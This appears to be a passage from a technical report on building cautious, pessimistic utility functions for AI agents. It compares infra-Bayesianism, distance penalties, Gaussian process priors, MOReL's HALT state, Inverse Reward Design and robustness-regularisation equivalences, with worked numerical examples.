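Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that such repairs reveal the irrationality they are meant to remove. After hearing "not yellow", the committed person bets on black if yellow would have paid 100 dollars and on red if it would have paid nothing. The ball isn't yellow in either case, so her choice depends on a payment she can no longer receive, much as people keep spending on a failing project because of what they have already spent. If she ignores that payment, she goes back to breaking her plans and paying to avoid information. They concluded that Ellsberg's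 choices come from misapplying a useful habit. In ordinary life, someone else often controls unknown odds, so people learn to be wary of them, and they bring that wariness into an experiment where nobody controls the odds.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied the same year that these results reflect a trade-off rather than irrationality. A person can't always make Ellsberg's choices, ignore what can no longer happen, and also follow her plans, so she has to give up one of the three. She may refuse information she values because she expects it to tempt her away from a plan she prefers, and keeping the plan matters more to her than the information. People who leave their credit cards at home to avoid overspending reason in the same way.

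Siniscalchi's defence makes the behaviour intelligible, but the person is still worse off than if she could bind herself. A designed agent may be able to bind itself easily, since its designers can have it follow the policy it chose at the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about payments that can no longer arrive would still apply, but it is less troubling as a feature of a policy, because two policies that behave identically when the ball isn't yellow can protect the agent to different degrees overall, depending on what happens when the ball is yellow.

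### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, developed a way to follow the original plan while still updating at each step. They introduced it in 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism. Its beliefs are sets of pairs (m, b). The first part, m, is like a probability distribution, but its total need not be 1. The second, b, is a fixed amount of utility. An act f is worth

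min over (m, b) in the set of m(f) + b,

where m(f) adds up f's utilities, each multiplied by the weight m gives to that state. An ordinary worst-case agent starts with probability distributions and with b equal to 0 in every pair.

When the agent observes something, it removes from m the states that the observation rules out. It adds to b the utility its policy would have earned in each of those states, multiplied by that state's old weight. It then shifts and rescales the whole set together, which doesn't affect the ranking of acts. Ordinary updating caused the problem in the urn example because it rescales each distribution separately and keeps no record of the ruled-out states.

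To see the difference, let 100 dollars be one unit of utility and let p again be the chance of black. After "not yellow", each pair has a weight of 1/3 on red and p on black. If yellow would have paid 100 dollars, each pair's constant b is 2/3 − p. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 − p = 1 − p, which falls to 1/3 when p = 2/3. A bet on black is worth p + 2/3 − p = 2/3 for every p, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. If yellow would have paid nothing, every b is 0 and the lowest values are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red, again as planned.

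The constant b stores exactly what Al-Najjar and Weinstein said a rational person should ignore. An infra-Bayesian agent uses it despite this objection, and can do so by keeping careful track of b, without recalculating its entire policy after each observation.

Kosoy and Appel also wanted to do without realisability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is a true and complete description of the world. A Bayesian's hypotheses each describe the world completely, and if none is true, her guarantees no longer hold. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose every second observation follows a simple pattern and the others come from a process too complicated for the agent to represent. Every complete hypothesis the agent can hold is false, but it can also hold the true partial hypothesis that the pattern governs every second observation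 and anything might happen in between. In favourable conditions, an agent with many such hypotheses will eventually do about as well as if it had known the true one from the start and prepared for the worst world that fits it.

This weakens the assumption but doesn't remove it, because at least one partial hypothesis must still be true. A hypothesis that rules out almost nothing will be true, but it guarantees very little.

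A partial hypothesis about values could specify that the utility function matches people's judgements in known territory and may take any value within set limits elsewhere. This would cover the loss of close friendship, which u1, u2 and u3 all missed. However, the original theory assumes that the agent knows its utility function and is ignorant about its environment. To apply it here, we again have to treat the correct utility function as an unknown fact about the world, and the agent needs observations that bear on that fact. The results also depend heavily on the limits. If nothing is known about unfamiliar plans, the worst-case rule gives each of them the lowest utility the designer allowed, and choosing that value raises the scale problem again.

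### When mistakes make things better

Infra-Bayesians imagine an opponent, called Murphy, who picks the worst permitted world. RogerDearnaley thinks Murphy is too hostile, because mistakes tend to lead to disorder and it generally takes a capable opponent to create anything worse. For the same reason, he sets his floor for pessimism at the result of random action. His example of a state worse than disorder is a minefield, which random grenades would make safer to cross by setting off some of the mines. In a city, random grenades would almost always make things worse.

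He therefore proposes "Entropic-Bayesianism", in which the agent sets the utility of complete disorder at 0 and Murphy makes the absolute value of utility as small as possible. In a good situation this is ordinary pessimism, but in a situation worse than disorder, utility is negative, so Murphy raises it toward 0 and the agent expects its mistakes to help.

Taken literally, the rule fails on the small example. Suppose disorder is worth 0 on the existing scale. Novel scores 60, 30 and −50, and the score with the smallest absolute value is 30, so the agent picks Novel even though u3 scores it at −50. We can avoid this by letting Murphy choose any weighting of the candidates. Novel's weighted average could then be anything from −50 to 60, including 0, so Novel is worth 0 and the agent picks Familiar. With this change, a plan gets its lowest score if all its scores are above disorder's value,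 and its highest if they are all below. If some are above and some are below, the plan gets the same value as disorder.

Suppose the situation is terrible, and staying put is worth −40 under every candidate. An untested change scores −70, −30 and −5 under u1, u2 and u3. Under the worst-case rule, the agent stays put. Under RogerDearnaley's rule, the change counts as −5, so the agent makes it, although the weighted average is −45. This rule is as extremely optimistic as the worst-case rule is pessimistic. His reasoning about disorder better supports the shrinkage formula, with the value of disorder as the prior mean. If the agent trusted its estimate halfway, the change would be worth −22.5, and the agent would still make it, but without relying on the best case.

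The minefield example also concerns errors about what will happen. A badly aimed grenade lands somewhere random, but an agent that is wrong about value may carry out its plan perfectly, and then there is no reason to expect a disordered result. If u3 is correct and the agent maximises u1, it will search for plans like Novel and complete them competently. By u3's standard, that agent is a capable optimiser with different goals, which is the exception RogerDearnaley allows. His argument gives a reason not to expect the worst from clumsy errors, but a skilled agent with the wrong utility function can still do far more harm than chance would.

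Changing the sign also makes the agent depend on an estimate of how bad disorder is, which RogerDearnaley accepts it may not know accurately. If the agent in the small example put disorder at 20, it would regard Familiar, at 10, as worse than disorder, and would choose Novel, which would be worth 20. Any estimate above 10 has the same effect, so anyone who could convince the agent that the present is worse than disorder could make a cautious agent reckless. RogerDearnaley expects situations worse than disorder to be very rare unless an opponent has created them, so an agent should want strong evidence of such an opponent before it changes the sign.

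## How can a utility function be made to fall off outside known territory?

A utility function with built-in pessimism assigns low utility to situations about which there is little evidence. The designer needs a reason for this, because a situation nobody has judged might also be wonderful.

### Why the unknown is probably worse

RogerDearnaley argues that a large change will probably make things worse, because natural selection and people's own efforts have already fitted people and their surroundings to each other. *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning?* describes utility after such a change as having "a lot more downside than upside uncertainty".

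A simple model shows how strong this argument is. Suppose n features describe a situation, and its value depends only on its distance D from an ideal point. Biologists use a model of this kind for random mutations. A change of size r in a random direction makes the squared distance D² + r² + 2rD cos θ, where θ is the angle between the change and the direction pointing away from the ideal. The change improves the situation only if cos θ is below −r/(2D). With many features, cos θ is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so the chance of an improvement is about Φ(−r√n/(2D)).

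With a hundred features, a change one tenth as large as D helps about 31 per cent of the time, and a change half as large as D helps about 0.6 per cent of the time. If the present were ten times as far from the ideal, the same two changes would help about 48 and 40 per cent of the time. In this model, being far from the ideal removes most of the case against large changes, but a random change is never more likely to help than to harm. RogerDearnaley's minefield is an exception because random grenades push it towards disorder, which happens to be an improvement, rather than in a random direction.

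The argument also has gaps that don't appear in the model. The claim that people would already have made any good change applies only to changes they could foresee and make. Vaccines would have been an improvement in every century before anyone could make one, and the main reason to build a very capable agent is that it could reach states people can't. The people who changed the world also did so mostly for their own benefit. A battery cage, for example, is carefully optimised for the people who keep the hen, not for the hen.

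Sometimes an agent can't stay in known territory. A patient with a fatal illness faces something new whether or not she takes an untested drug. The agent should then compare the drug with what will happen without it, not with her health last year. So the argument supports a low starting estimate of the utility of large changes to ordinary surroundings, but evidence about a particular change should be able to raise that estimate.

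### Subtracting a penalty for distance

The simplest method is the distance penalty from the small example, which subtracts points from a plan's average for each unit of distance. The agent's choice depends on the size and shape of the penalty.

| Penalty | Familiar | Variant | Novel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit | 10 | 11.4 | 19 | Novel |
| 2 per unit | 10 | 10.4 | 9 | Variant |
| 5 per unit | 10 | 7.4 | −21 | Familiar |
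| 0.5 per squared unit | 10 | 11.9 | −21 | Variant |

With a penalty proportional to distance, the agent picks Variant only if the rate is between about 1.84 and 2.4. If the penalty grows with the square of distance, the agent picks Variant at any rate from about 0.17 to 2.4. Squaring penalizes small departures lightly and large ones heavily, so the designer has more room for error in setting the rate.

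A plan with a high enough average can still win despite the penalty. At 2 points per unit, a plan at distance 10 wins if its average is above 30.4, and a strong optimiser will look for such plans. If the estimate's errors grow faster with distance than the penalty does, searching further out will eventually find a plan whose error outweighs the penalty. The penalty is also the same in every direction. A plan that protected privacy far more than people do now could be as far from known territory as Novel, and would lose the same 20 points.

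### Starting from a low prior

RogerDearnaley's low prior works differently, and a Gaussian process gives it an exact form. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any evidence, the value of each situation is normally distributed around a prior mean m, and a function called a kernel, k(d), gives the correlation between the values of two situations a distance d apart. After one exact observation y, the estimate at distance d from it is

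m + k(d)(y − m).

This is the shrinkage formula that Smith and Winkler used to correct for the optimiser's curse, except that the weight on the evidence depends on distance instead of noise. Suppose the agent has observed a value of 10 at one point, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2).

| Distance | Correlation | Estimate, prior mean −20 | Estimate, prior mean 10 | Share of original standard deviation left |
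|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −1.8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −15.9 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −19.7 | 10 | 1.00 |

The estimates far from known territory are low only because the prior mean is low. With a prior mean of 10, the agent is just as uncertain at distance 3 but expects the same value there as in known territory.

Unlike a distance penalty, the low prior has a floor, since with a single observation of 10 no estimate falls below −20. Observations in known territory have almost no influence far away, so an optimiser finds no high estimates to exploit there. If someone tries a distant situation and finds it good, the estimates around it rise without anyone having to redraw the boundary by hand.

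The drawback is that the agent may never move. If its only observation is a value of 10, no other situation can score above 10, so it stays where it is however slowly the correlation fades. It will move only after several observations show that value rises in some direction. RogerDearnaley expects that an agent with very cautious priors and little data might do nothing, or ask its operators to turn it off.

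A smooth kernel can also cause overestimates between observations. Suppose the agent has observed utilities of 10 and 12 at two points that are two units apart. With the kernel exp(−d²/2) and a prior mean of −20, its estimate for the midpoint is about 13.1, higher than either observation. The estimated function climbs steeply from −20 to the first point, and because the kernel favours curves that bend gradually, the function overshoots before coming down again. An optimiser would choose a point in this bump. With the kernel exp(−d), which allows sharp corners, the estimate for the midpoint is about 0.1. The choice of kernel therefore matters as much as the choice of prior mean.

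### Sending the unfamiliar to a bad end

A designer can give all unfamiliar situations the same very low score, rather than lowering their scores by degrees. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) does this for programs that learn to act from a fixed set of recorded data. The program first learns a model that predicts which state each action leads to. A detector then labels each combination of state and action "known" if it can guarantee that the model's predicted probabilities are within a distance α of the true ones, and "unknown" otherwise.

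Next, the program changes its model so that every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and the reward is −κ at every step. Finally, it searches for the policy that does best in the changed model. In practice no one can guarantee accuracy directly, so Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same data and label a combination unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold.

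They prove that when κ is the largest possible reward, a policy's value in the changed model can exceed its true value by only a limited amount. Part of that amount is 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, meaning how much each step counts relative to the one before. The rest comes from errors about where the program starts. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the first part is 19.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, so the guarantee is useful only if the model is extremely accurate in known territory. The changed model can also underrate a policy by a further amount, which depends on how soon the policy enters unknown territory and is zero if it never does.

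Discounting reduces the penalty for entering HALT later. With the same figures, HALT is worth −100 from the moment the program enters it. A safe policy that earns 0.1 per step forever is worth 10. A policy that earns 0.5 per step for 100 steps and then certainly enters HALT is worth about −4.9, so the program chooses the safe policy. If HALT comes after 200 steps instead, the riskier policy is worth about 29.9, and the program chooses it. A designer who wants an agent to stay out of unfamiliar situations permanently would need a much larger κ or less discounting.

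In tests with four simulated robots, planning with an unprotected model often worked well at first. But for three of them, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggested that the program was exploiting the model's errors. With HALT, progress was steadier, and the value in the changed model never rose far above the real one. Performance still depended on the data, and a simulated four-legged robot scored about 1,000 with recordings of random behaviour and about 3,700 with recordings of a partly trained policy.

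*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind, but MOReL deals with uncertainty about what will happen and assumes that the rewards are known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a version that also learns the rewards, and contrasts its hard cut-off with the graded penalty in MOPO, a similar method. To guard against errors about value, the detector would have to flag situations where the utility estimate is unreliable, even when the agent can predict every physical detail.

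The hard cut-off makes no correction to estimates on the known side. In the small example, a boundary at distance 5 sends Novel to HALT but leaves Variant with its full average of 12.4, although u3 scores it at 9. An optimiser will also tend to pick situations just inside the boundary, where the uncorrected estimates are least reliable. A graded penalty partly corrects these estimates, but a high enough estimated utility can outweigh it.

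The terminal state must also be worse than continuing in known territory. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a terminal state with a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. This deters a program whose ordinary rewards are positive. If every step in known territory had a reward of -1, ending the episode at 0 would be better than continuing, and the program would choose to enter unknown territory.

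### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

Knowing that it doesn't know the value of unfamiliar situations isn't enough to make an agent avoid them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows why, using the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target. She wants it to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she tests it on maps with only those two kinds of ground. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought about.

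The robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, instead of as the definition of it. It assumes that she is more likely to write a given function if the behaviour it produces on the training maps scores well by her true standard. In symbols, if w* stands for her true reward function, the probability that she writes w is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward, under w*, of the behaviour that w produces in training),

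where β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a distribution over her true reward function. Two functions that differ only in how they score lava give the same total on every training map, so her choice tells the robot nothing about which is right. The robot correctly concludes that it doesn't know how she feels about lava.

Yet this conclusion doesn't stop the robot from driving through the lava. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Michael Cohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), points out that the expected reward of the unseen lava is still 0. Suppose a route across one square of lava saves 0.4 points of travel, and the reward for lava is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Crossing is 0.4 points better on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note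 that when only the rewards are uncertain, averaging over reward functions gives the same plans as using the average function. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) infers a similar distribution from reward functions written for several environments and plans with its mean.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add the caution separately. Their robot samples reward functions from its distribution and picks the route with the best worst case. Crossing the lava could now be 0.6 points worse than going round, so the robot goes round. The system in *Learning to be Cautious* also uses a separate routine for caution, which optimizes for the worst k of N sampled reward functions.

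The robot can take the minimum over the sampled utility functions once for the whole route or separately at each step. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both options. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the separate minimum much more reliable. They suggest this is because each kind of ground then needs only one sampled function that scores it low, whereas a single minimum for the route needs one function that scores every kind low. The functions also need a common zero point, for the same reasons that candidate utilities on different scales did. The team tried scoring the robot's starting state as zero, scoring the average features of its training behaviour as zero, and comparing each route with all other possible routes. Using the training behaviour worked best, perhaps because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

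A low prior would also have kept the robot out of the lava. If the robot expected −1 from any kind of ground it had never seen, crossing would average 0.6 points worse than going round, so maximizing expected reward would be enough to keep it out. The designer therefore has to supply the pessimism, either in the decision rule or in the prior. In both cases the robot avoids good surprises too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they think follow-up questions to the designer will be essential. Uncertainty helps with that, because a robot that knows it is unsure about lava has a reason to ask.

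Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand control to a human mentor. It does so when the reward it expects the mentor to achieve exceeds the worst-case reward of its own best policy by more than a random margin. Unfamiliar actions look bad in the worst case, so the agent tends to defer when it would otherwise have to try something new. Cohen acknowledges that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may never learn to do much better than the mentor.

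### What counts as far away

All these constructions need a measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. The small example assumes that Novel is ten times as far from known territory as Variant. A real agent has to estimate that distance from a description of the plan, and a poor measure can make a well-chosen penalty ineffective.

Probability density is an obvious way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can fail. A program learns from its training examples how likely different inputs are, and treats unlikely ones as strange. However, models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihood alone can't identify the training data or inputs like it, and suggested that the models capture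 low-level statistics rather than meaning.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images get higher likelihoods, and proposed correcting for complexity. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues offered a more general explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), which is that the most probable outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but this happens less than once in 30,000 attempts, and a normal sequence has about ten tails. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether inputs have about the same likelihood as the training data, which flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low.

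The same mistake could be dangerous in a utility function. A world that had lost most of its plants, animals and people would be simpler than ours, so a crude density measure might rate it as highly familiar and apply almost no penalty.

Another approach measures the distance from a situation to the nearest example in the evidence. The result depends on how the designer describes situations. Suppose a hundred features describe a city, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and privacy is one of them. Abolishing privacy changes one feature by 1, so the new city is at distance 1 from the old one. Repainting every building might change 25 features by 0.5 each, which puts the repainted city at a Euclidean distance of 2.5. By this measure, repainting the city takes it much farther from known territory than abolishing privacy does.

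Dividing each feature by how much it varied in the evidence fixes this example. Privacy never changed in any situation people judged, so even a small change to it would count as enormous. But many harmless things never changed either, and the evidence doesn't show which new changes matter. For instance, all the situations people judged are in the past, so every plan for next year would look extremely strange.

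A network trained on human judgements can learn features that matter more than paint or dates. But training gives it no reason to represent anything that never affected those judgements, and that may be what changes in a new situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot identified the ground using a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, and the robot's uncertainty didn't help much because the lava no longer looked new. Kidambi and colleagues note that their detector needs enough data near the situation in question and a good way of representing situations. Without these, it may label a situation unknown even though the model predicts it accurately.

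People judge unfamiliar things partly by which familiar things they resemble. In *Breaking the Optimizer's Curse*, RogerDearnaley imagines an agent that has never met lava but has burnt itself in a fire. The lava glows and gives off heat, so the agent suspects that it is a kind of large fire and stays away. It could test this safely by throwing in a twig. Distance from familiar situations alone can't explain this behaviour, because a situation that resembles a known disaster deserves a lower score than one that resembles nothing the agent knows. Unlike a flat penalty for unfamiliarity, a Gaussian process handles this case if the evidence includes bad examples and the distance measure places lava near fire.

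### Measuring unfamiliarity by prediction error

A more recent method uses a network's errors to measure the distance from known territory. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies it to choosing among a language model's answers. The model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. As N grows, the optimiser's curse makes the system more likely to return an unusual answer that the reward model scores too highly.

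Yu and colleagues took the idea from research on curiosity, in which a program explores by seeking situations where one of its predictions fails. They reverse the sign, so a failed prediction counts against an answer.

1. A frozen copy of the reward model reads a question and an answer. Its internal activations at a chosen layer form a list of numbers, T, which represents what the reward model noticed.
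2. A second, smaller network, the predictor, reads the same question and answer and outputs its own list, P. Engineers train it to match T on ordinary answers that the language model wrote to training questions. This requires no human ratings.
3. For each new answer, the system computes the squared distance between P and T. The predictor has practised only on typical answers, so a large error suggests that this answer is unusual.
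4. The system subtracts λ times this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues rescale both the scores and the errors to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that λ directly sets how much unfamiliarity counts. They call the result a lower confidence bound, but in this report's terms it is a distance penalty, because the prediction error isn't a standard deviation and isn't guaranteed to match the size of the reward model's mistake.

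The method depends on the predictor matching the reward model well on familiar answers but poorly on strange ones. A predictor powerful enough to copy the reward model everywhere would make small errors on strange answers too, and the penalty would vanish where it is most needed. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer a lightweight predictor, even though a larger one matches T more closely. In an older version of the method, from curiosity research, the predictor is trained to imitate a network with random weights. Yu and colleagues instead use the reward model's own features as the target. These features reflect what matters for judging answers, so an answer counts as strange only if it differs in ways they capture.

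This choice brings back the weakness of learned features. If the reward model never learned to represent some property of an answer, neither T nor the penalty will respond to it. The training data also define familiarity by what the language model usually writes, which isn't necessarily what people have judged, so a mistake the model makes all the time would count as familiar.

Things other than an answer's quality also affect the measure. Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong answer to an arithmetic question about laundry, which the reward model scored very highly. The penalty pushed it far down the ranking, but they think this was probably because the answer didn't give its result in the required format. The penalty might also have pushed down a correct answer that ignored the format, and a wrong answer in the usual format might have counted as familiar and received little penalty.

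## Are the two approaches equivalent?

When an agent knows exactly what each plan would bring about, each approach can reproduce the other's choices. In the small example, the worst-case rule scores Familiar, Variant and Novel at 10, 9 and −50. An agent that maximised a single utility function with these three values would make the same choices.

We can also turn a single pessimistic function into a set of utility functions. Subtracting 2 points per unit of distance from the average gives scores of 10, 10.4 and 9. The matching set contains every utility function that differs from the average by at most 2 points per unit of distance. The lowest score that any function in this set gives a plan is the average minus the penalty, so the worst-case rule over the set makes the same choices as the penalized function. A designer who sets the penalty at 2 is therefore acting as though the average is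 wrong by at most 2 points for Variant and 20 for Novel. Of the three candidates, only u2 stays within those limits. u3 scores Novel 79 points below the average, so the penalty would have to be at least 7.9 points per unit to cover it.

The comparison is harder when plans have uncertain results. The agent then has to combine scores for several outcomes, and the lowest scores for different outcomes may come from different candidate utility functions.

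### A case where they coincide

Suppose people have judged the situations x₁ to xₙ and given them the values y₁ to yₙ. The agent can measure the distance d(x, z) between any two situations, and it assumes that value changes by at most L points per unit of distance. Its candidates are all the utility functions that fit the observed values and respect this limit. Then the lowest value that any candidate gives a situation x is

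l(x) = max over i of { yᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ) }.

For example, suppose the agent observes a value of 10 at point 0 and 12 at point 2 on a line, with L = 3. The first observation implies that the value at point 5 is at least 10 − 15 = −5, and the second implies that it is at least 12 − 9 = 3. Both bounds hold, so l(5) is the higher one, 3.

Every candidate must satisfy every limit of this kind, so no candidate falls below l anywhere. To finish proving the formula, we have to show that l is itself a candidate.

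- It fits the observations. At xⱼ, the j-th term in the formula is yⱼ, and no other term is higher as long as the observed values respect the limit L among themselves.
- It changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose the i-th term is the highest at x. Moving from x to z increases the distance to xᵢ by at most d(x, z), so that term falls by at most L·d(x, z), and l(z) is at least as high as the term. The same argument from z to x limits the change in the other direction.

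The two approaches also agree when a plan has several possible outcomes. Every candidate assigns each outcome at least as much utility as l does, so no candidate gives the plan a lower expected utility than l does. Since l is itself a candidate, its expected utility is the minimum. An agent that maximises the expected value of l is therefore following the worst-case rule while maximising a single utility function that falls with distance from the evidence.

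Mathematicians call l a McShane–Whitney extension. The matching upper limit is the smallest of yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ), which is 21 at point 5. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the two limits to measure how strongly the observations constrain the value at a point. At point 5 the gap is 18 and the midpoint between the limits is 12. The value of l is 9 below that midpoint, or 3 points for each of the 3 units to the nearest observation. Beyond point 2, l is therefore exactly the midpoint minus a distance penalty with a rate of L.

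Between the two observed points, l dips to 8, and unlike the smooth Gaussian process, it never rises above the highest observation. But this also means an agent maximising l never has a reason to leave the best situation it has observed, no matter how many observations suggest that value is rising in some direction.

The result depends on L, and the evidence can show only that a given L is too small. The two observations differ by 2 points over 2 units, so L must be at least 1. With L = 1 the value at point 5 is 9, and with L = 6 it is −6. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) takes its limit from the steepest slope of an expert-supplied utility function, so the limit is only as reliable as that function. In the small example, u3 falls by 60 points over the 10 units from Familiar to Novel, so any set that includes u3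 needs L to be at least 6. Raising L enlarges the set, and *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) warns that the worst-case rule can become excessively conservative when the set is large.

### What a set of candidates needs

The proof worked because the set contains its own lower envelope, the function that gives each outcome the lowest score any candidate gives it. For any set with this property, the worst-case rule is the same as maximising the envelope.

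If a finite set lacks the property, the two methods give different scores to any plan that gives every outcome some chance of happening. Each candidate scores at least one outcome higher than the envelope does, so each gives such a plan a higher expected utility than the envelope does.

Some kinds of evidence always leave the envelope in the set. If every candidate rises with wealth, or rises more slowly as wealth grows, so does the envelope. If every candidate scores one certain outcome at least as high as another, the envelope does too. But evidence about gambles can rule the envelope out. Suppose a person says that an equal chance of outcomes A and B is as good as something worth 5 points. A function that scores A at 10 and B at 0 fits her statement, and so does one that scores A at 0 and B at 10. Their lower envelope scores both outcomes at 0, so it values the gamble at 0, which contradicts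 her statement. Combining the lowest scores into one function can therefore lose evidence that every candidate fits.

### Credit for hedging

In the earlier example with the same two candidates, Maccheroni's worst-case rule values the equal chance at 5, while the envelope values it at 0 because it takes the minimum for each outcome. If we add a plan that is certain to lead to C, which both candidates score at 4, the worst-case rule picks the gamble and the envelope picks C.

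No other utility function over outcomes would reproduce the worst-case scores. If p is the chance of A, the worst-case value of the gamble is

min{10p, 10(1 − p)} = 5 − 10·|p − ½|.

The worst-case value is 0 when either outcome is certain and rises to 5 when they are equally likely. The expected value of a single utility function changes in a straight line as p changes, so it can't rise and then fall. The average across the candidate utilities is 5 for every p. The worst-case rule subtracts a penalty from that average, but the penalty depends on the probabilities in the whole plan, not on either outcome alone.

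Whether the hedge should get this credit depends on the decision. If a thousand towns face the same choice and half get A while the other half get B, the average is 5 points per town under either candidate, so the hedge works. A single town ends up with either A or B, and that result scores 0 under one of the candidates. Someone who trusts expected utility would still value the gamble at 5. But if the candidates are different ways people might extend their values, a designer may want a result that people can accept whichever way they go, and then the envelope is the better guide.

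Giving up the hedge also removes the dynamic inconsistency. Once the coin has landed on A, the worst-case value of A is 0, so an agent that applies the worst-case rule afresh would pay to swap A for C, reversing its earlier plan as in the Ellsberg urn example. An agent that maximises the envelope chooses C from the start and has no reason to switch, because it uses one utility function and one set of probabilities throughout.

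### Errors that all the candidates share

The approaches can also differ when every result is certain, if the designer applies the worst-case rule to a short list of candidate utilities but makes the single utility function pessimistic with a distance penalty. Suppose u1, u2 and u3 score Novel at 60, 55 and 50, and all three scores are far too high, perhaps because all three utilities omit the loss of close friendship.

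| Rule | Familiar | Variant | Novel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 12.4 | 56.5 | Novel |
| Worst case | 10 | 9 | 50 | Novel |
| Mean minus five standard deviations | 10 | 2.9 | 37.0 | Novel |
| Average minus 5 per unit of distance | 10 | 7.4 | 6.5 | Familiar |

The worst-case rule accepts Novel because its lowest score is 40 points above Familiar's. A lower confidence bound also accepts Novel, even when it subtracts five standard deviations, because the standard deviation of the candidates' scores for Novel is only 3.9. Both rules respond to disagreement among the candidates, and here the candidates nearly agree. The distance penalty takes 50 points off Novel without using that disagreement.

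The penalty doesn't detect the error, though. It would also make the agent refuse Novel if the plan really were worth 56.5, and the agent would lose 46.5 points by staying with Familiar. The penalty rate must also exceed 4.65 points per unit for Novel to fall below Familiar. At 2 points per unit, the rate that led to Variant in the original example, Novel scores 36.5 and the agent accepts it.

We can give the worst-case rule the same protection by adding, for each candidate, every function that differs from it by at most 5 points per unit of distance. The lowest score for Novel is then 50 − 50 = 0, and the rule picks Familiar. So the shared error shows a weakness in the list of three functions rather than in the worst-case rule. A list fails when it omits the true utility function, which is the problem of realisability. The enlarged set is more likely to contain the true function, or at least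 one that scores Novel as low as the true function does.

### Penalties on whole plans

The formula for hedging suggests that penalties on a whole plan, instead of on particular outcomes, link the two approaches more closely. One such penalty, used to keep a language model close to its reference version, measures how far the model's policy (its probabilities of taking each action) has moved from the reference version's.

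Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that maximising an objective of this kind amounts to preparing for a worst-case reward function. Let r be the given reward, μ a description of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and Ω a convex penalty with strength ε. Then

max over μ of { E_μ[r] − ε·Ω(μ) } = min over r′ of { best(r′) + ε·Ω*((r − r′)/ε) }.

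Here best(r′) is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve under r′. An imaginary opponent replaces r with r′ to make best(r′) as low as possible, but incurs a penalty for the change. The function Ω*, the convex conjugate of Ω, gives this penalty. It is the largest value of E_μ[h] − Ω(μ) over all μ, where h is the rescaled change in reward. Husain and colleagues also show that the best policy for the penalised objective is a best policy for the reward the opponent chooses.

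Suppose a program chooses between two options with rewards 1 and 0, its reference policy picks each half the time, and the penalty is the relative entropy with ε = 1. The program then picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time, and its expected reward minus the penalty is about 0.62. The opponent's best reply is to lower the first reward from 1 to 0.62 and raise the second from 0 to 0.62, which removes the difference that the program was exploiting. Every policy then earns 0.62, so the program could not have done better.

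*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) describes the full set of changed rewards under which such a policy still earns at least its original penalised value. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) works in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible errors in the reward. It shows that the worst-case rule subtracts the set's support function, which here is the most that any error in the set could lower the policy's expected reward. In the hedging example, if we start from a reward of 5 for each outcome, the possible errors are +5 for A with −5 for B, or the reverse. If a policy always picks A or always picks B, one of these errors lowers its expected reward by 5, so its penalty is 5. If it picks each half the time, the +5 and −5 cancel, and its penalty is 0.

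The worst-case rule therefore always amounts to a penalty on whole plans, but only sometimes to a penalty on situations. The mathematics doesn't show that the penalty guards against errors anyone has reason to expect. For example, a relative-entropy penalty is smaller for options the reference policy takes often, even if people have never judged those options.

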